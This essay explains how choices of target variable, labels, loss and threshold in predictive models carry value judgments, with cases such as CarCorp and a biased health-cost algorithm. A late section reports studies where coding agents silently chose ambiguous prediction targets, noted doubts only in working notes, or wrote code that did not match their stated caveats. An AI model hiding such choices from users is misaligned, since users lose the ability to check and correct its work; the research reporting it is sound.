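# How practitioners discover the value questions inside technical design choices

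## How technical settings come to carry value judgments

Predictive models are computer programs that use records of past cases to estimate something unknown about a new one, such as whether a patient has cancer or whether a borrower will repay. Hospitals, banks and courts use these estimates to decide whom to treat, lend to or release. Building a model involves choosing many settings that look purely technical, but some of them also determine who will bear which kind of mistake. Choosing those settings requires a value judgment, which evidence alone cannot settle because it depends on which outcomes matter, how much, and to whom.

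Philosophers of science have argued since 1948 over whether value judgments belong in technical work. A more practical question is whether practitioners notice them. "Practitioners" here means anyone who makes or directly shapes the technical choices, including product managers and analysts as well as engineers, data scientists and researchers.

### Four choices in one model

Suppose a health system has 10,000 patients with long-term illnesses and enough nurses to give a few hundred of them extra care, such as home visits and help with medicines. The managers want this care to go to the patients who need it most, so they ask for a model that ranks all the patients by need. Need is a construct, a quality that cannot be measured directly. The team has to turn the managers' goal into a task it can train a model on, a step called problem formulation.

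Value judgments first enter through the choice of target variable, the measurable outcome that the model will predict. Any outcome the team picks is a proxy for patients' need for care. The developers of one widely used American algorithm chose next year's cost of care, which gives a lower ranking to patients who are ill but seldom get treatment. Predicting avoidable emergency admissions instead would move some of those patients up.

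Suppose the team settles on avoidable admissions. It now needs labels for past cases, so reviewers have to decide which of those admissions a nurse could have prevented. The labels the team treats as correct become its ground truth. If the reviewers mark every doubtful admission as unavoidable, patients with similar histories will get lower scores and lose their place to others.

The next setting is the loss function, the formula that sets how heavily each kind of mistake counts during training. A false negative here is a patient who needed help and got none, and a false positive is a patient who got visits without needing them. If the team counts a false negative ten times as heavily as a false positive, doubtful cases get higher scores, so more of them clear any given cut-off.

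That cut-off, or threshold, is the score above which the programme enrols a patient. Lowering it means fewer people who needed a nurse go without one, but nurses have less time for each patient and spend more of their time on people who would have been fine without them. If the budget seems to determine the threshold, whoever set the budget made this choice.

All four choices are in place before deployment, the point at which the system begins to affect real cases.

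### The argument from inductive risk

Richard Rudner made the classic argument that technical choices carry value judgments in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Earlier writers had pointed out that scientists choose their research problems and have human prejudices, but opponents could easily answer that problem choice comes before the science starts and that prejudice is a failure to do science properly. Rudner argued that the scientific method itself requires value judgments, because scientists accept and reject hypotheses that evidence never completely verifies. To accept a hypothesis, they must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's examples, anyone would demand far more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles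 isn't defective.

In statistics, researchers make this judgment when they choose a significance level. Testing at the 5 percent level means accepting that, where no real effect exists, about one test in twenty will still seem to show one. Rudner quoted an admission in a textbook of the day that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk." He added that values cannot support the hypothesis itself. Wanting a drug to be safe is no evidence that it is safe, and how bad an error would be affects only how much evidence to require.

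Rudner and Hempel applied their argument to the final decision about whether to accept a hypothesis. Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended it to earlier decisions about which method to use, how to classify the data, and how to interpret the results. Douglas's best example concerns dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats that American regulators came to rely on heavily. Pathologists have read the same liver slides from the female rats at least three times, for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990. Each reading produced different tumour counts. The seven pathologists who read the slides in 1990 used a new classification system meant to make the task clearer, but they still disagreed and settled the doubtful slides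 by majority vote.

If a pathologist calls every borderline growth harmless, some cancers will be missed, dioxin will look safer than it is, and regulators may permit too much of it, whereas calling every one malignant will make industry pay for protection nobody needed. Douglas considers whether blinding would remove the problem, since a pathologist who does not know which rats got dioxin will lean the same way on all of them. Blinding would help in many studies, but here the two higher doses had left visible liver damage, so an experienced pathologist could tell which rats had received them. Larger groups of animals reduce both kinds of error, but a study with 200 rats already cost about $3 million. The reviewers who label cases for the patient model are in the same position as the pathologists when they decide whether a borderline admission was avoidable.

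In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Gabbrielle Johnson argues that people who hope for value-free algorithms in machine learning tend to place the values in the data at one end and the decisions at the other, and so leave out the design choices in between. Tom Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* (2025) relates one of Johnson's examples, a program that picks out human shapes in images. An error rate that is tolerable when the program switches on an office light would be intolerable in a self-driving car.

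### Why not just report the probability?

The standard objection is that scientists should leave these value judgments to others. Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, proposed that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses, but state how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine is probably, but not certainly, free of live virus. A physician is deciding whether to inoculate a child, and a veterinarian whether to inoculate a monkey. A single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" cannot suit both, because a mistake would have such different consequences, but both can use the same probability to decide.

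Jeffrey's arithmetic for such decisions weights how good or bad each outcome is by how likely it is. Suppose someone thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, the sum is 4 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 3, which is positive, so the rational choice is to skate. If the soaking is five times as bad, the sum is 4 × 1 − 1 × 5 = −1, and the skater should stay ashore, even though the evidence about the ice is the same.

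Rudner had anticipated the objection, writing that scientists who state a hypothesis's probability have already accepted another hypothesis, that the probability has that value. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but counted the point among the most serious difficulties for the view. Jeffrey also admitted that the proposal looks nothing like ordinary science, where textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a degree of confirmation.

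Douglas has a better reply. Researchers decide what counts as a tumour before anyone has a probability to report, and the people who use that probability never hear about the doubtful slides, so they cannot weigh the risk involved. The dispute continues. Markus Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, argues that a perfect reasoner in an idealised setting need not make such value judgments, while Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, holds that scientists who advise governments must make them, for deep-seated practical reasons. Both could be right, because the scientists who advise governments are not perfect reasoners. Steele's question is more relevant to a study of what practitioners do.

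Jeffrey's objection, whatever its merits for science, is much weaker once a system acts on a cut-off. It assumes that someone, like the physician or the veterinarian, receives the probability and weighs the stakes. Some models do show a doctor a risk estimate and leave the decision to the doctor, but a programme that automatically enrols everyone above a certain score has nobody in that role. Whoever set the score has in effect accepted the hypothesis "this patient needs extra care" for everyone above the line and rejected it for everyone below. Jeffrey allowed that a scientist might take on a separate decision for each use, but a team that fixes a threshold makes one decision for every clinic and every patient, which is what Jeffrey warned against. A formula can convert the relative seriousness of the two errors into a threshold, but somebody still has to judge how serious each error is.

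The same consequences of error can enter earlier, when developers train a model. Koray Karaca's *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (2021) examines models that sort cases into two classes and are trained with a penalty for each kind of error. A bank that is most worried about defaults will want a heavier penalty for lending to someone who fails to repay than a bank that is eager for new business. The two sets of penalties can produce different models from identical data, and the data provide no reason to prefer either set.

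Not everything in machine learning is necessarily a value judgment. Karaca holds that checking a model's predictions against the labels in a test set is purely factual, and that values come in when someone asks whether the match is good enough for the intended use. Sterkenburg also finds that many design decisions have straightforward reasons of accuracy behind them. For instance, the designers of an early network for reading handwritten digits built in the assumption that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere. But they also used a loss function based on squared errors instead of a plain count of mistakes, because their training method needed a formula with smooth slopes. They made that choice for convenience, not because the evidence required it, but unlike with the penalties in the patient model, it is hard to see who would have been worse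 off for it.

### Errors, value judgments and contested values

Even with clean data and correct code, the team must make a value judgment about how many needless home visits are worth one avoided admission. By contrast, if code drops every patient whose surname contains an apostrophe, that is a technical error, even if it hurts some groups more than others. Anyone who sees the bug will agree that it is one and roughly how to fix it.

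Many value judgments are uncontroversial. Karaca notes that developers of cancer classifiers set the penalty for a missed tumour well above the penalty for a false alarm, and few people would want the reverse. A value is contested when informed people still disagree after seeing the same evidence. One example is how much industry should pay for a margin of safety against dioxin. Emanuele Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes a less obvious example, in which a team assembling medical data decides whether to include patients from an underserved area, whose records may be full of gaps. Including them makes the data more representative but less clean. Ratti adds that "representative" can mean several things, depending on which social, ethnic or technical factors the team thinks important.

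People can disagree without disagreeing about values. Two pathologists who differ over a slide may be disagreeing about biology, in which case one of them is mistaken. When neither can tell what the slide shows, deciding which way to lean is a value judgment. A team that mistakes a value judgment for an error will search the data for a correct answer that isn't there. If it mistakes an error for a difference in values, it will hold a discussion when it should be fixing the code.

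### What counts as noticing

Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required, before the first atomic explosion, for the hypothesis that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He also wondered whether they had ever consciously asked themselves the question in that form. He conceded that what working scientists are aware of "cannot be settled from the armchair".

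Socio-technical integration research (STIR), a programme that places social scientists and humanities scholars inside laboratories, distinguishes three stages in how values and social circumstances enter technical choices. In the de facto stage, they shape a choice without anyone recognising them. In the reflexive stage, practitioners recognise them. In the deliberative stage, practitioners explicitly take them into account when they decide.

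An analyst who leaves the patient model's threshold at 0.5 because that is the software's default is at the de facto stage. Douglas observed the same habit with significance levels, which researchers mostly take from the tradition of their field or from their statistics package. The analyst reaches the reflexive stage on realising that 0.5 excludes people with a 40 percent chance of an avoidable admission, even if nothing changes as a result. The team reaches the deliberative stage when it works out how many patients each of several thresholds would miss and how many needless visits each would cause, and then uses those numbers to choose. It may well choose 0.5 again. Because the stages describe awareness, it is impossible to tell from the final setting which stage a team had reached.

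People's choices can carry a value judgment even when they have no value in mind. Sterkenburg borrows a distinction from the philosopher Ward between the reason that moves someone to act and the reason that would justify the act. In Ward's example, a politician votes for better care of the elderly because he owns nursing homes, but defends the vote in public by talking about inequality. The analyst chose 0.5 for convenience, but anyone justifying it would still have to mention the patients.

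Ethnographers spend weeks or months alongside a team and can see a de facto choice as it happens, so theirs is the best method for studying choices that nobody remarks on. However, they can cover only a few teams, and their questions may prompt practitioners to notice value questions they would otherwise have missed. For *What happens in the Lab* (2011), Daan Schuurbiers partly checked for this by working closely with four doctoral students for twelve weeks and interviewing four others only at the start and the end, but eight people are too few to measure the size of any effect.

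Interviews can cover many more workplaces and bring out people's reasons, but interviewees can report only what they noticed and still remember, and hindsight can make events seem more orderly than they were. An experiment that randomly gives a prompt to some practitioners and not others can show whether the prompt itself has an effect, but the task is usually artificial, with no deadline and no manager waiting for the result. Audits, in which testers compare a system's outputs across groups of people, can reveal who bears the errors even when the builders never thought about it. However, an auditor cannot tell from the outputs alone whether somebody chose a threshold deliberately or overlooked it.

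## Choosing what the system predicts

A team usually picks its target variable early, before anyone knows whether the project will work. Passi and Barocas (2019) give the most detailed account of how that happens in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. One of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company from June to November 2017. While there, the researcher conducted more than 50 interviews with data scientists, analysts, managers and executives, and took more than 400 pages of field notes.

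### From lead quality to a credit score

The company owned a car-finance business that Passi and Barocas call CarCorp. CarCorp collected details from people who wanted a car loan but had low credit scores (300 to 600) or very little credit history, and sold those details to car dealers as "leads". Its project manager wanted to use data science to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

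Nobody had a settled definition of lead quality. Some people thought it depended on the applicant's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. All agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and they narrowed this down to whether the dealer could finance the purchase. But each dealer had its own approval process, so one might lend to an applicant whom another had turned down. The team therefore set out to match each applicant with the dealer most likely to approve a loan.

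Matching required records of whom the dealers had approved. CarCorp handled close to two million leads in 2017, but few dealers reported back, because they had little to gain from it. The data scientists said they could not do the matching with so few records and told the business team to invest in collecting more. In the meantime, both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they had.

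Credit scores seemed promising because dealers relied on them heavily. American law barred CarCorp from getting exact scores from the credit bureaus without each applicant's consent, and applicants had no reason to give that consent to a firm that wasn't lending them money. CarCorp had approximate score ranges from business partners and lending agencies for about 10 percent of its leads. Those ranges improved its predictions of who could get finance, so the business team asked whether machine learning could estimate the ranges for the other 90 percent.

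The partners' credit score ranges were incompatible. One partner might use a band from 476 to 525, while another used 451 to 500 and 501 to 550. While a data scientist called Alex worked on reconciling them, the business analysts found a simpler approach. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting a loan. If only that threshold mattered, Alex could place most of the mismatched bands on one side of it or the other. A good lead then came to mean a person with a credit score above 500.

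That left the many people in the 476 to 525 band, who could be on either side. Alex's models sorted them barely better than chance. Free tax data did not help, and the team would have had to buy some commercial data to find out whether it would. Two months later the company halted the project.

Each change of target would have changed who benefited. Under the matching plan, almost every applicant would have gone to some dealer, though a minimum probability of approval could still have excluded a few. Under the credit-score plan, CarCorp would have treated everyone below the line as impossible to finance, even if dealers had lent to such people before, so a dealer happy to lend to someone with a score of 480 would no longer have seen those customers. The goal from the start was to keep the dealers, and it never included the applicants' interest in getting a loan, let alone an affordable one.

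Passi and Barocas point out that sticking with matching would also have had a drawback. The model would have learned the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices, whereas a plain credit score might have led dealers to consider people they used to overlook. Choosing between the two means deciding whether it matters more to give each applicant the best chance of a loan or to avoid repeating the dealers' biases.

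Nobody at CarCorp debated this as an ethical question. Passi and Barocas found that practical constraints, such as missing data and the price of buying more, shaped the target far more than anyone's moral commitments did. At each step the team found a workable way around an obstacle, so it never had to compare "send each applicant to the likeliest dealer" with "discard applicants below 500" as two ways of treating people. Everyone also kept calling the goal "lead quality", which made the change harder to see. By the end, one business analyst was blaming the failure on the thousands of reasons a person might have bad credit, and no longer talked about what makes a lead good.

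The timing also made a debate less likely. An ethical review seems premature while the project may be cancelled within a month, and by the time the model works, the choice of target is an old decision that few teams reopen.

CarCorp's goal sounded harmless, but the team made value judgments as it translated the goal into something a model could predict. In other cases, people can object to the goal itself without looking at the model. Passi and Barocas describe American universities that use prediction to get the most tuition out of their scholarship money. A university could spend $20,000 on a full scholarship for one needy student. If it instead splits the money among four wealthier students who will pay the rest of their tuition, it takes in an extra $240,000 over four years.

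CarCorp never used its model, so the harm to applicants is hypothetical. Passi and Barocas also chose this project because they could see the work of defining the problem unusually clearly in it, although they saw similar dynamics in several other projects at the company.

### Making do with the data at hand

Data scientists elsewhere describe much the same process. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed eight data scientists in education and seven in healthcare. Each described a past project and then worked through a hypothetical one, in which they chose among several outcomes to predict. They first considered the outcomes on their merits, then with charts showing how well a model could predict each.

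"Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making things out of whatever is to hand. Textbooks on measurement tell researchers to define a construct, design a way to measure it, and only then collect data. The interviewees mostly started with data that already existed, often collected for some other purpose, and looked for an outcome in it that would do. They judged each candidate on five criteria:

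- validity, or how well it captures the construct
- predictive performance
- simplicity
- portability to other places
- the resources it would need

When a candidate fell short, they had five ways of changing it.

| Strategy | What the data scientist does | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Piggybacking | Reuses a target from a similar project | Predicting whether a university applicant's grade average will exceed 3.0, because other admissions teams had done so |
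| Composing | Combines several outcomes into one | Measuring "academic work ethic" from school grades and test scores together |
| Swapping | Replaces one outcome with another | Predicting kidney problems instead of heart problems in people with diabetes |
| Bridging | Predicts a cheap measure and checks it against an expensive one | Estimating reading ability from an early lesson in teaching software, then checking it against the few test scores available |
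| Refining | Adjusts a definition in small steps | Revising the rules for which animals in veterinary records count as having a disease |

The CarCorp team and the researcher in the diabetes example were both swapping. The researcher first tried to predict heart problems, found that hard, and switched to kidney function because it was closely related to the blood measurements already in the data. The switch was controversial because those measurements were so close to the definition of kidney trouble that the model was partly predicting something from itself. The researcher accepted this because the project was only meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about it in a clinic. A clinic that used such a model to find patients at risk of complications would overlook those with failing hearts.

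The "work ethic" measure involves a less obvious judgment. Its designer predicted students' grades from their test scores and treated grades lower than predicted as a sign of poor work ethic. Some evidence supported this, as students whom the model rated poorly were more willing to copy homework, and its predictions matched later graduation and dropout fairly closely. But a teenager with an evening job or a sick parent could have the same gap between grades and test scores, and the label would make that look like a character flaw.

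Interviewees compromised on validity much more readily than on predictive performance. Several had a fixed minimum for performance, and one would go ahead only if a model reached an AU-ROC of 0.7. AU-ROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case that had the outcome than to one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that people compromise less on performance because it comes as a single number, whereas judging validity means weighing several kinds of evidence. But the 0.7 threshold is a convention, like the 5 percent significance level. A model that scores 0.68 may be more useful than one that scores 0.85 if only the first predicts something patients need. In several projects, the researchers also found signs of what they call standard erosion, in which a team accepts slightly less validity with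 each new version of the target.

Colleagues can push in the same direction. One interviewee built a measure of student "engagement" out of several outcomes, but engineers and product managers distrusted it when it contradicted their beliefs about new features. The interviewee went back to a single outcome seen as hard data, although the combined measure was more valid. In effect, the engineers and product managers influenced how their own features were evaluated.

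Some interviewees did notice value questions. A data scientist at a maths-tutoring company could have got a better target by asking schools to test pupils more often, but thought this would take learning time from children with already crowded timetables. They accepted an imperfect measure because the use was not "high stakes", and would have been stricter about university admissions. This reasoning applies Rudner's argument about the seriousness of mistakes to the choice of a target. However, the interviewers asked everyone whether they had ever felt unsure about a target, so the interviews probably contain more reflection than an ordinary working week.

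### The coeliac model

Only one of the fifteen described abandoning a project because of a flaw like this. That data scientist was building a model to flag patients in a general clinic who might have coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. The model learned from past test results and predicted them accurately.

Only patients who already looked ill to their doctors had test results. The model had learned to predict which of those patients would test positive, but the clinic planned to use it on everyone who came in. It might have done badly on patients whose doctors didn't suspect they were ill, who had the most to gain from being flagged.

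The team could not have seen this in the accuracy figures, because the cases used to check the model came from the same group of tested patients. The data scientist found the flaw by comparing the people in the data with the people the model would score. The team found no feasible workaround, so the data scientist stopped the project, even though it had strong support and was heading towards completion.

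Guerdan and colleagues attribute the discovery to the data scientist's own interest in biostatistics and care about method. A colleague trained only in machine learning might well have deployed the model. But the data scientist learned of case-control methods, a family of biostatistical techniques that Guerdan and colleagues describe as tailor-made for the problem, only after the project ended. If they are right, the clinic may have lost a useful tool because the data scientist learned of these methods too late.

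The mismatch between the two groups of patients was a technical error. The value judgment was deciding that the risk to patients outweighed the project's existing support and the work already done on it.

### When trying another target takes seconds

Changing a target used to take days or weeks of rebuilding. Software can now train and score a model for a new target almost immediately, which lets people compare more options but also makes it easier to choose a target just because it scores well. In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) tested how this affects people's choices.

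The participants were 48 science and engineering students who had taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning. They imagined working for a university during the Covid-19 pandemic. One task was to find students with mental health problems, so that the university could offer them therapy. The other was to find students whose grades were slipping, so that it could offer them tutoring. For each task, the participants could predict one of ten survey outcomes or join two with "or", which gave 55 possible targets. The mental health outcomes ranged from often worrying about one's mental health to often washing one's hands.

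Each participant did both tasks, using a different version of the software for each. There were four versions, and 24 people used each one. All four showed how well a model predicted the chosen target, measured by sensitivity, which is the share of positive cases the model correctly identifies.

- The baseline version made no recommendations.
- The performance-first version ranked the targets by sensitivity.
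- The relevance-first version ranked them by how closely they matched the goal, as estimated by a language model that compared the wording.
- The Pareto-front version showed both scores and put at the top the targets that no other target beat on both.

Participants who used the performance ranking chose much less relevant targets than those who used the relevance ranking or the Pareto version, by 1.33 and 1.34 standard deviations respectively (these are values of Hedges' g, for which researchers conventionally call 0.8 large). The baseline group, which had no ranking, also chose less relevant targets than those two groups, by 1.14 and 1.16. But the performance group's targets scored higher on sensitivity, by 0.84 standard deviations compared with the relevance group's and 1.13 compared with the Pareto group's. The baseline group's targets also scored 0.84 higher on sensitivity than the Pareto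 group's.

Guo and colleagues measured relevance with the same language-model score that people in the relevance and Pareto versions saw on their screens, so the relevance figures partly reflect the help those people had in scoring well. When the researchers used participants' own judgments of relevance instead, the performance group's shortfalls shrank to 0.78 and 0.84. The baseline group's shortfall against the Pareto version was 0.75 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.066). There is therefore good evidence that ranking targets by performance draws people away from the goal, but weaker evidence that fast feedback does so on its own.

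The record of what baseline participants looked at shows that, on average, they began with highly relevant targets and gradually moved towards ones that the model predicted better. They examined about 15 targets in under seven minutes. Someone who needed a week to examine each one would probably have stopped after a few relevant targets.

Participants did not seem to notice. In all four versions they rated their final choice as about "moderately relevant" to the goal, and said they had given similar weight to relevance and performance. Groups of 24 are too small to rule out a modest difference in those ratings, but the differences in what people chose were large.

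The participants were students doing an exercise, and none of them would have to justify a target such as frequent hand-washing to a counselling service that used the predictions. Guo and colleagues accept that experts may have a firmer idea of what makes a model useful. The researchers also set up the task so that the most relevant outcomes were the hardest to predict, so the size of the drift is weak evidence about datasets where more relevant outcomes are easier to predict. Relevance itself is open to dispute, since four students who compared pairs of targets in a separate check agreed only moderately about which was more relevant.

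### Cost as a stand-in for need

Outside researchers examined one target with serious consequences when it was already in use across the United States. In October 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues reported in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* on a commercial algorithm that predicts patients' cost of care for the next year. Health systems use the prediction to decide who needs extra help, and by industry estimates they apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The hospital in the study automatically marked patients with scores in the top 3 percent for enrolment in a programme that provided this help. It referred anyone else above the 55th percentile to their doctor, who considered whether the programme would help.

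The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. Although the algorithm did not use race, Black patients at the threshold for automatic enrolment had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the enrolment threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of those enrolled automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

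The gap arose because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to likely reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors and discrimination by doctors. The algorithm predicted those lower costs correctly. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so a developer who checked the cost predictions by race would have found almost nothing wrong. Passi and Barocas warn of a similar problem in policing, where a model trained and tested on arrest records can look accurate no matter how unevenly the police make arrests.

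Finding the problem required both the scores and the medical records, which Obermeyer and colleagues had. They worked independently and contacted the manufacturer only after they had finished. Their study cannot show whether anyone at the company had already wondered about using cost.

Cost was a reasonable choice, since the programmes aim partly to save money and sicker people generally cost more. The rest of the industry also used cost, and the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted it. But the programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, so the manufacturer could just as reasonably have predicted only the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, or predicted illness directly. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models that differed only in their target, and looked at the 3 percent of patients each rated as highest-risk.

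| Target | Black patients in the highest-risk group | Share of all costs that the group accounts for | Share of all active chronic conditions that the group accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the selected group, while that group's share of all costs falls by 4.4 percentage points. A health system could defend any of the three targets, but each would send the nurses to different people.

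Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if it had picked those with the worst predicted health. The doctors had a decision to make, as in Jeffrey's proposal, but they received a forecast of spending.

After hearing from the researchers, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent. The new target still required someone to decide how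 much weight to give health relative to cost.

When the study came out, the researchers and the manufacturer were still planning to build improvements into a future version, so the 84 percent is a result from testing and does not measure any change in who received care. The case has since become a standard example in research on choosing targets. One healthcare data scientist whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed in 2023 said the medical industry commonly trains separate models for several outcomes and combines their predictions, which is close to the 2019 remedy, though this is one person's impression.

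### Targets that coding agents choose

Analysts increasingly leave part of this work to coding agents, language models that write and run code with little supervision. If the request is vague, the agent has to choose what the system predicts, and the user may never learn that it made a choice.

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents say so when a prediction target is unclear. The researchers took 51 prediction tasks with a clear target and made the target unclear. In one task, the original instruction was to predict the "count" of bicycle hires. The researchers renamed that column "val_1", added a decoy column, "val_2", with the same spread of values, and asked the agent to predict "value". Nothing in the files showed which column the user wanted.

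Five agents, running on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, built a working model that predicted the wrong column in 39 to 63 percent of runs. The two columns were equally plausible, so guessing would have produced about the same result. More importantly, at most 4 percent of the agents' final answers flagged the ambiguity in a way that let the user overrule the choice, even though some agents had acknowledged it in their working notes.

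When the researchers let the agents ask one question before starting, the share of wrong targets fell to between 2 and 24 percent. Getting them to ask at the right time was harder. Agents encouraged to ask questions asked pointless ones on clear tasks, many of them about style, while those discouraged from asking often stayed silent, particularly in a second set of tasks where the missing information was how the user would score the result. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception. Under the discouraging instructions, it asked about 94 percent of the unclear targets and none of the clear ones. Real datasets usually have more informative column names than "val_1", so these figures do not show how often agents pick the wrong target in ordinary work.

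Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested newer models on a more realistic problem, in which past decisions change the outcomes in the records. This problem affects programmes like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Suppose 100 patients have identical records. Of the 60 who had a nurse, 6 went into hospital, as did 16 of the 40 who had no nurse. The overall rate is 22 percent, but the rate without a nurse is 40 percent. A model trained on everyone will estimate such patients' risk at 22 percent and may rank them below people who need a nurse less, because nurses have helped patients like them.

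The programme needs to predict E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without the intervention for someone with characteristics X. A model trained on all patients instead estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome given past decisions about who got the intervention. One remedy is to train only on patients who did not get it. This works if the records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and if some patients of every kind did not get the intervention.

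Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for healthcare, child welfare and employment. When the prompt gave no hint about the problem, none of the first six models they tested addressed it in healthcare or child welfare. The five newer models addressed it in 2 percent of their responses in healthcare, 23 percent in child welfare and 78 percent in employment.

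In 40 percent of the newer models' healthcare responses and 57 percent of their child welfare responses, the explanation acknowledged that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code didn't account for this. One such response, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, said that the predictions described risk under past screening practices and not risk without services. A user would have to read that statement carefully to learn that the predictive model had the wrong target, because running the code wouldn't reveal it. Well over half of the newer models' healthcare responses neither fixed the problem nor mentioned it.

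The newer models nearly always got the target right once the prompt described the intervention and how the predictions would be used. When prompts specified the target, the assumption behind it and the method, 99 to 100 percent of responses were correct. But a user can specify the target and method only after noticing the problem, as the builder of the coeliac model did.

People also tend to accept what an agent proposes. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92 percent of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their agent had been randomly told to favour. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the figure overstates the agents' influence. But with two equally attractive measures and no influence, only about half would have agreed with their agent.

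An agent can also choose which outcome to report after seeing the results. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes how an agent studying employment might see a larger effect among teenagers than among adults and decide to report on teenagers. The usual significance test is then generally invalid, because the agent has used the same data to choose the question and to answer it. If an agent tested 20 independent outcomes with no real effect in any of them, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one would be significant at the 5 percent level. Human researchers do this too, but an agent's selection can be replayed, so a reviewer can examine how it chose the outcome.

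## Deciding what counts as a correct label

After a team has chosen its target, somebody has to determine the right answer for each past case. Some answers are already in the records, such as the cost of a patient's care. Others require judgment, such as whether a nurse could have prevented an admission, and the team must decide what to do when its reviewers disagree.

### From guideline to ground truth

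The work usually starts with a guideline that defines the categories and how annotators (the people who assign the labels) should treat doubtful cases. For the patient model, it might define an admission as avoidable if a nurse's visit in the week before would probably have prevented it. Changing "week" to "month" would make more admissions count as avoidable, even though what happened to the patients would be the same.

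Clients who pay for labels tend to control the labelling guidelines. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) is based on several weeks of fieldwork at two image-labelling companies and 24 interviews with annotators, managers and computer vision practitioners. The researchers found that clients turned their own needs into the labelling instructions. Annotators still had to interpret each image, but within categories the client had chosen.

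The team also has to choose annotators, who may be a few specialists or a crowd of people paid by the task. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) argues that annotators' social identities affect their labels, and that their perspectives keep influencing models long after they have finished the job.

When annotators disagree, the team can retrain them, ask them to talk it over, or take a majority vote. Voting is the most common method because it is quick and cheap. The team then treats the resulting labels, typically one per case, as ground truth, and uses some of the cases to train the model and the rest to test it. From then on, "accurate" means "agrees with these labels". An output that matches the outvoted annotators' label counts as an error, even if those annotators were right.

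### Five reviewers and a split vote

Suppose three hospital doctors and two community nurses review 1,000 past admissions. All five agree that 300 were avoidable and 500 were not. The other 200 involved patients who had been getting worse at home for several days. The doctors call these admissions unavoidable because the patients were very ill by the time they arrived, but the nurses call them avoidable because a visit earlier in the week would have caught the decline.

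The team could take a majority vote, use a soft label that records the share of annotators who gave each answer, or let one expert overrule the panel.

| Method | Label for each of the 200 disputed admissions | Total counted as avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 (unavoidable) | 300 |
| Soft label | 0.4 | Equivalent of 380 |
| Override by a senior hospital doctor who agrees with the doctors | 0 | 300 |
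| Override by a head of community nursing who agrees with the nurses | 1 (avoidable) | 500 |

The nurses make up 40 percent of the panel, but under the majority vote they have no effect on the disputed labels. A model trained on those labels will learn that a nurse could not have helped people who decline slowly at home. If the team had hired two doctors and three nurses, the same voting rule would have produced 500 avoidable admissions, so whoever picked the panel largely determined the disputed labels.

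The soft label keeps the disagreement during training, but the programme's threshold then turns each score into a decision to enrol or not. A common loss function here gives each disputed case a penalty of −[0.4 ln *p* + 0.6 ln(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the model's score. The penalty is smallest when *p* is 0.4, so a well-trained model will score similar patients at about 0.4. If the programme enrols everyone above 0.5, none of these patients gets a nurse, exactly as under the majority vote, but they all get one if the threshold is 0.35.

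The 0.4 is the share of this particular panel who thought a nurse could have prevented the admission, not the probability that a nurse could have. It would be 0.6 if a third nurse replaced one of the doctors. Readers also can't tell from the number whether the two dissenters were the nurses or just two people who had misread the notes.

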